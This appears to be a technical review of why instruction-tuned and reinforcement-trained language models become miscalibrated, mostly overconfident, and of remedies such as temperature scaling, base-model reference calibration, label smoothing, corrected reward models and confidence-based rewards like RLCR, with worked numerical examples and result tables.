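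Nakkiran and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy for the network to learn. A correction is easy only if the network can estimate the distribution of its answers from the question alone, because it has to start adjusting the probabilities at the first token. The network can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but much less plausibly when asked for the result of a long calculation.

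Calibration does not prevent false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an obscure person's birthday. A calibrated model that never learned the date can spread its probability over many dates, which accurately reflects its uncertainty, but any date it writes will probably be wrong.

### Why training on rewards need not

Suppose a model meets a class of questions that it cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Next-token training has the lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Now suppose reinforcement learning pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is

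0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest when p = 1. The best policy is always to answer A. The samples then agree 100% of the time, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. If the starting model gives A 60% and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the formula for the best model under RLHF multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.2/0.1). This raises them from 1.5 to about 11, or a probability of 92%. Developers often set β to zero for RLVR, which removes the penalty.

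DPO also does not correct miscalibration as next-token training does, because its loss depends on the margin between two responses, not on how often each answer is right. In RLHF, reward models that favour confident wording can add to the problem. This does not mean that training on rewards must ruin calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues say only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

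### What over 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, a harder maths collection, OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples and called for a short answer, a full sentence or, for the maths questions, a chain of thought. They ran over 650 evaluations.

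Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. A base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. Many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

These comparisons mix several kinds of tuning, so a set of three related models is more informative. Zephyr is a chat model built from the Mistral-7B base model by supervised tuning followed by DPO. The base model and the supervised version were both better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised tuning keeps the next-token loss and DPO replaces it. However, this is only one model family, and the result does not show what DPO would do without the supervised stage.

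### Why written reasoning breaks calibration

Chain of thought worsened calibration even without alignment tuning. On both maths sets, base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first.

Suppose a base model writes 50 solutions to the apples problem from the start of this report. Of these, 28 (56%) reach the correct answer, 9, which is about what two steps at 75% accuracy each would give. The other 22 contain various slips and end in different wrong totals, none of them common, so the vote picks 9. If every problem on a test went this way, the voted answer would be right 100% of the time at 56% confidence, for an ECE of 0.44.

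A model could lower its next-token loss here by putting more probability on solutions that end in 9. But to do that from the first token, it would have to estimate its final answer before working it out, and it writes the steps because it can't. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small LoRA additions to predict the distribution of five Qwen2.5 base models' answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easy to predict were well calibrated, and those whose answers were hard to predict were mostly using chain of thought.

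This kind of underconfidence applies to the voted answer. A solution picked at random from the 50 would be right 56% of the time, so 56% is accurate for a single attempt but too low for the vote.

Tuned models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder maths set. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a tuned model's confidence is always too high on multi-step problems, or apply a correction measured on easy problems to hard ones. Better calibration also isn't a reason to skip the written steps, because a model that answers directly with 15% confidence and 15% accuracy is perfectly calibrated but wrong 85% of the time.

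### Which stage does the damage

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the Mistral result. It reports that supervised tuning damaged calibration and that RLHF did little further harm.

Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on two sets of instructions and measured its confidence in a single token, which was the next word of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, or the letter of an MMLU answer. One set was Alpaca, 52,000 examples that GPT-3 generated from 175 tasks written by people, and the other was about 11,000 exchanges written by OpenAssistant volunteers. They cut both sets to the same size for a fair comparison.

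Ordinary supervised tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and the harm generally grew with each of three passes through the data. Tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm. After one pass, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes reversed this. Tuning with LoRA did little harm on either dataset.

The two groups measured confidence differently, but that probably isn't the main reason for the conflict. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used the probabilities of answer letters to track the Mistral and Zephyr models through each stage, and its results agreed with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. It also tracked AlpacaFarm, another tuning recipe, which starts from LLaMA-7B.

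| Experiment | Starting model | Measure of confidence | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | One token | Calibration worse | Little further change (PPO) |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Agreement in meaning | Calibration better than after DPO | Calibration much worse (DPO) |
| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Answer letter | Confidence unchanged | Confidence much higher (DPO) |
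| He and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Answer letter | Confidence higher | Confidence higher still (PPO) |

The data and the length of training explain more. Alpaca's examples are very similar, and Zhu and colleagues trained on them three times. The argument for calibration depends on the loss on new text, which can start to rise while the loss on a small, repeated training set keeps falling. The model then becomes overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same explanation for overconfident image classifiers, which developers often train past this point. Supervised tuning should do less harm if the data is varied and training stops early enough, and the first-pass results on MMLU suggest that it can even help.

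Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF did little harm to calibration also doesn't show what full-parameter RLHF would do to a well-calibrated model. They applied RLHF only to the model that three passes of Alpaca had already left poorly calibrated, and they used LoRA, which had limited the damage in their own supervised experiments. In the AlpacaFarm models, confidence continued to rise during RLHF.

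The four experiments probably mean that supervised tuning can preserve or damage calibration, depending on the data and the number of training passes, while preference tuning tends to raise confidence unless something limits how far the model changes. However, the starting models also differ, and no experiment has varied one factor at a time across both stages.

### Choosing an answer and choosing a format

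A model's probability for an answer letter combines two things: how likely it is to answer with a letter at all, and which letter it prefers. He and colleagues write this as

p(answer) = p(answer | format) × p(format).

Suppose a base model answering a multiple-choice question starts its response with a letter 30% of the time and, when it does, chooses B 80% of the time. The probability of B is then 24%, so the model looks very unsure. With five solved examples in the prompt, it almost always starts with a letter, and the probability of B rises to about 80%. This is why the Llama base models tested by He and colleagues were underconfident without examples and well calibrated with them. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can therefore hide the damage tuning does to calibration if the prompts contain no examples.

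Tuned models already start their answers with a letter, so format doesn't explain their overconfidence. Across seven tasks, the tuned versions had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than their base models at every size from 7 to 70 billion parameters. At larger sizes, the accuracy gap shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained. Solved examples made little difference to the calibration gap.

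He and colleagues then trained LLaMA-7B on a trivial task, which was to pick the option that contains a given word. Some versions learned only the format, such as writing "(A)" instead of "It's (A)". Others learned only which option to choose, or both together. They tested all the versions on MMLU:

- Learning the format left accuracy, confidence and calibration close to those of the base model with examples, whether the method was supervised tuning or DPO.
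- Learning which option to choose made the model overconfident, and DPO did this more than supervised tuning.

The training task had nothing to do with the subjects in MMLU, so training a model to be sure about easy choices can make it too sure about unrelated hard ones. The experiment used one small model and a task where format and choice are easy to separate. In ordinary conversation, the same words carry both content and style, so developers have no obvious way to train one without the other.

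### More confidence in a model's own answers

The chat template adds a further effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used the probabilities of the answer letters to test six open models on MMLU, in base form and in tuned form with and without the template.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
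|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised both the accuracy and the expected calibration error (ECE) of every model. On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase. The larger model in each family had the smaller increase.

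Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used only 285 questions, or five per subject. Small samples push the ECE above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, so the base models' calibration errors may be partly noise. The increases for Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 are much too large for noise to explain.

Asking the models to state their confidence did not solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the four options in turn and asked how likely each was to be right. When the models answered with a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models with the template. Because three of the four options are always wrong, a model that gives every option a high probability does especially badly on this test.

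They then placed the same answer to the same question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The tuned models were more confident in the answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, 27 points when they used a scale from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points when the researchers asked whether the answer was true and measured the probability the model assigned to "true".

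The difference also appeared on GSM8K, averaging 10 to 20 points depending on the method, but it varied widely between models. For Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B, five of the six differences were about 3 points or less. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the differences on MMLU were 8 to 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since one version of the question asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Confidence was too high in both cases. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the average total was 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for the model's own.

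On long tasks, this bias could make errors harder to catch, because every earlier step in a solution is the model's own. Tsui's finding fits this: models corrected an error less often in their own half-finished answer than in a user's message. But the experiment included no base models, so it doesn't show that tuning created the bias.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking scheme may still score a fair answer containing made-up facts above "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about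 four others: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. It adds that the incentive to guess is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess earns something on average.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing. On the remaining 400, the first outputs "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 40 right. The second model scores 64% and the first 60%, although the second gave 360 wrong answers and the first gave none. Developers who choose between checkpoints by such scores will tend to keep the one that guesses.

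The same rule can shape the model directly during RLVR. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight responses, seven are "I don't know" and one is a correct guess. The guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training makes guessing more likely. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are zero, and training does not make guessing less likely.

Guessing and overconfidence are separate faults, since a model could guess every time and still report 10% confidence. But a benchmark that ignores confidence gives developers no reason to keep it accurate, and if a model never answers "I don't know", anyone who reads only its answers can't tell when it is uncertain.

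Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how much scoring contributes to overconfidence in tuned models. Changing the reward tests this more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during RLVR significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the view that the usual reward contributes to wrong guesses, though it doesn't show that the models' confidence became more accurate.

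## Restoring calibration after tuning

The remedies for overconfidence depend on how much access someone has to the model. A user who sees only its output probabilities can rescale them. A user who also has the base model can use its confidence as a reference, and a developer can change the training.

Judging a remedy takes two measures, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. ECE alone is not enough because it can fall just because a model gets more answers right. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested Llama3-8B on GSM8K before and after ordinary RLHF. The model reasoned in writing and then stated its confidence. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was at least 98% both times,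 so it had not become more cautious. AUROC went from 0.51 to 0.52. Random scores would give 0.5, so the model's confidence was almost useless for choosing which answers to check.

### Rescaling the output probabilities

A model gives each possible answer k a score zₖ, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number T:

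pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 95% and answer B 5%, or odds of 19 to 1. Setting T to 2.5 raises the odds to the power 1/2.5, which reduces them to 3.2 to 1, or a confidence of 76%. An answer at 60% drops only to 54%.

Dividing every score by the same positive temperature T doesn't change which option scores highest, so the model's accuracy stays the same. If every question has two options, the order of the questions by confidence doesn't change either, so the AUROC also stays the same. With more options, that order can change. For example, at T = 2.5, the top confidence falls from 60% to 47% on a question with probabilities of 60%, 39%, 0.5% and 0.5%, but from 62% to 39% on a question where the other three options share the rest equally.

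In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested temperature scaling on an Anthropic model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model was badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Having one value work for all three is useful because choosing a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, which a user may not have for a new task. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

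Temperature scaling does not reduce accuracy as long as the user applies the temperature T only when reading off the confidence. Generating text at a temperature of 2.5 would make the text erratic. The method fails if the rescaled confidence is too high on some tasks and too low on others. This is a real risk for multi-step problems, where Nakkiran and colleagues found both overconfidence and underconfidence in tuned models.

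### Using the base model as a reference

A base model is often well calibrated on short answers, so its probabilities can be used to choose the temperature T when the correct answers aren't known. The user runs both models on the same questions and chooses the T that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. For example, if a question has two options and the base model gives A 70% while the tuned model gives it 95%, a T of about 3.5 makes them match.

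This works less well when the models disagree, because the base model's 70% then refers to a different answer. Pushing the tuned model's confidence towards that 70% can set T far too high and leave the tuned model underconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) therefore proposes DACA, which uses only the questions on which the two models agree. The reference model doesn't have to be the tuned model's own base. Using the Gemma 3 12B base model, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070, so the approach can work on commercial models if their developers expose the answer probabilities.

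Leaving out the disagreements discards a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin et al., 2026) found that the typical tuned model disagreed with its base on 28.9% of medical exam questions and 46.7% of maths word problems. In a disagreement, tuning may have corrected the base model's answer or introduced a mistake. This is a reason for some doubt about the new answer, but the base model's low probability for that answer can overstate the doubt if tuning made the model more accurate.

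SupportCal weights each disagreement according to how plausible the tuned model's answer is under the base model and some other base models. This lowered the average ECE from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051 on the medical questions, and from 0.078 to 0.057 on the maths questions. Most of the improvement came from using a reference at all. On the medical questions, the tuned Gemma 3 4B model's ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.092 with DACA and to 0.029 with SupportCal.

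Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DiCal*, fit a separate temperature for disagreements. They estimate the chance that the tuned model is right as

p(either model is right) × p(tuned model is right, given that one of them is).

Suppose the base model gives its own answer 50% and the tuned model's answer 30%. The first factor is then 80%. The second factor depends on how strongly the layers after the point where the two models diverge support each answer. If it is 60%, the target confidence is the product of the two factors, 48%.

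On MMLU, DiCal lowered the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.138 to 0.007 without changing its answers. An earlier version, Dual-Align, was less consistent. It lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.108 to 0.029, while a temperature fitted to known answers lowered it to 0.015. For Qwen2.5-32B, Dual-Align lowered the ECE only from 0.113 to 0.092.

A low overall ECE can also hide miscalibration. If answers at 80% confidence are right 90% of the time when the models agree and 70% when they disagree, the two errors cancel in a bin with equal numbers of both kinds of answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore measure the two groups separately, which is a useful check on any of these methods.

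For longer answers, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues) feeds the tuned model's response into the base model and uses the average probability the base model assigns to the response's tokens as the confidence. This means running a second model on every response. On a long solution, the average would probably depend more on how predictable the wording is than on whether the answer is right.

### Label smoothing in supervised tuning

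Ordinary supervised tuning treats the next token in the training response as 100% certain. Label smoothing takes a share β of that certainty and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary, so the target for the training token becomes

1 − β + β/K.

With β = 0.1, the target is just over 90%, and a model that gives the token more than that has a higher loss.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models with and without smoothing. These are the results on a version of MMLU in 42 languages, with the effect of smoothing on accuracy in percentage points:

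| Model and tuning data | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with smoothing | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | +0.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | −0.1 |
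| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 | +0.1 |

Smoothing repaired most of the damage that tuning did to calibration, with almost no downside. It helped less on a harder test with up to ten options per question, where Llama's expected calibration error after tuning on OpenHermes fell only from 0.159 to 0.153.

Too much smoothing can lower accuracy or push confidence below accuracy, so a developer should watch for both. Huang, Lu and colleagues don't report whether smoothing made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also didn't apply preference tuning after smoothing, and that tuning could make the models overconfident again.

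### Correcting the reward model

In RLHF, part of the overconfidence comes from the reward model. Leng and colleagues took pairs of preferred and rejected responses and added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response. When they compared two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even for rejected responses. A model trained on such rewards learns to state high confidence whether or not it is right.

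They tried two corrections to PPO. PPO-M retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, with the loss

−log σ(R(y⁺, high) − R(y⁺, low)) − log σ(R(y⁻, low) − R(y⁻, high)),

where "high" and "low" are the confidence scores attached to the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. The reward model learns to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

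PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, gets a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. A response with a reward of 1.5 ends up with 1.9 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.2 if it stated 20%. For a response with a reward of 0.5, the results are 0.1 and 0.8, so low confidence pays better.

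On GSM8K with written reasoning, Mistral-7B had an expected calibration error of 0.415 after ordinary PPO, 0.338 after PPO-M and 0.377 after PPO-C. The AUROC rose from 0.52 with ordinary PPO to 0.60 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C, and both methods raised accuracy by about two points. Their scores on two chat benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

The model was still very overconfident. One likely reason is that both methods rely on preferences and neither checks whether an answer is correct, so a well-written wrong solution can get a high reward. A developer can test for the bias by giving the reward model the same wrong answer with a confidence of 9 and with a confidence of 2. The correction has failed if the version with the 9 still gets a higher reward.

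### Rewarding accurate confidence

When a program can check the answers, the reward can cover confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence earns 0.20 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36, the maximum. In general, if an answer is right with probability p, the model does best by stating p, which earns p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

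Not every scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty for miscalibration, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.07 on average, even if the model states 60% confidence. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. The squared penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on the logarithmic rule for factual questions, so it is worth checking accuracy as well as calibration in that case.

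*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates the RLCR reward to the payoff of a user who accepts answers only above a confidence threshold t. The user gains 1 − t from each accepted right answer and loses t from each accepted wrong one. Integrating this payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half of the RLCR reward, so the training suits users with different tolerances for error.

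Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, and separately on maths. "Other tasks" are benchmarks outside the training domain.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, answer reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
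| Maths, answer reward only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Maths, supervised warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

RLCR improved both measures and lowered accuracy by less than a point on the training tasks. Its very low ECE on HotpotQA may be partly due to the test's design. Damani and colleagues removed needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, and a model can learn to lower its confidence when one is missing. On other tasks, ECE was still 0.21 or higher without the warm-up.

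The warm-up used 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. It gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other tasks by 7.1 points compared with RLCR alone, possibly because the model lost some of its prior knowledge.

The reward mattered more than having the model discuss its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, and its responses averaged 113 tokens instead of 249.

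Confidence rewards can fail if a model always states the same number. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward. After 437 steps, the average stated confidence was still between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The settings had little tuning, so the method might still work on this model. A likely cause, described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that the model learns only from confidence values it already produces. If all eight responses in a GRPO group state 90%, right answers earn 0.99 and wrong ones −0.81. Once GRPO standardises the rewards, the advantages are the same as with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so training doesn't push the model towards a different confidence.

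A developer should look at the spread of stated confidence values as well as the expected calibration error (ECE). *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an RLCR model's confidence remained concentrated at high values. That model had a lower ECE than the paper's own method on familiar problems, but not on unfamiliar ones.

### Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning

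Another option is to finish with a short supervised stage. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on seven tasks. For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, they measured confidence by the probability of the chosen label. For GSM8K and factual questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and calculated

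confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

The training data included these self-checks. For comparison, they also trained the model on the same data with GRPO and with DPO. The results are averages over the seven tasks:

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

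Supervised tuning, GRPO and DPO all lowered the ECE, but only supervised tuning made confidence clearly better at identifying wrong answers. With GRPO and DPO, the ECE fell largely because accuracy rose, and DPO made the AUROC worse.

Tuning on the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. Accuracy on factual questions without documents still fell by 1.7 points. Xie, Liu and Yao tuned and tested the model on the same seven tasks, so the results may not carry over to new ones. A drop in accuracy or a flat AUROC would suggest that the stage isn't working.

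In another experiment, the model searched for documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Before the extra tuning, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions on which it searched from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0% or 100%. After supervised tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 70%, the model searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching.

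### Tests on long chains of thought

The results for temperature scaling, base-model references and label smoothing come mainly from answers a few tokens long. Even the maths word problems in the SupportCal test were multiple-choice. These remedies may not work as well after a long solution. Base models are poorly calibrated when they use chain of thought, which makes them a weaker reference. The earlier steps also usually determine the answer before the model writes the final line, so the probability of that line is high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

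Damani and colleagues measured this effect in their ordinary reinforcement-learning models. After maths training, the probability of the final answer had an AUROC of 0.52, so rescaling it would not have given a useful warning of wrong answers. After HotpotQA training, the AUROC was 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69, but the ECE was 0.36. Temperature scaling might have corrected much of this calibration error without retraining.

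The corrected reward models, RLCR, and the final supervised stage have all been tested on GSM8K with written solutions, and RLCR has also been tested on the harder MATH-500. Newer work addresses longer reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the confidence reward to the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) counts the tokens in a solution where a second model's predictions differ sharply from the first's, and tests this on competition problems, including AIME. This method needs no retraining, but the best cut-off for a "sharp" difference varies between model families, so a user would have to set it using problems with known answers. None of these experiments tests an agent over dozens of tool calls, where confidence would have to stay accurate as the agent's own mistakes accumulate.
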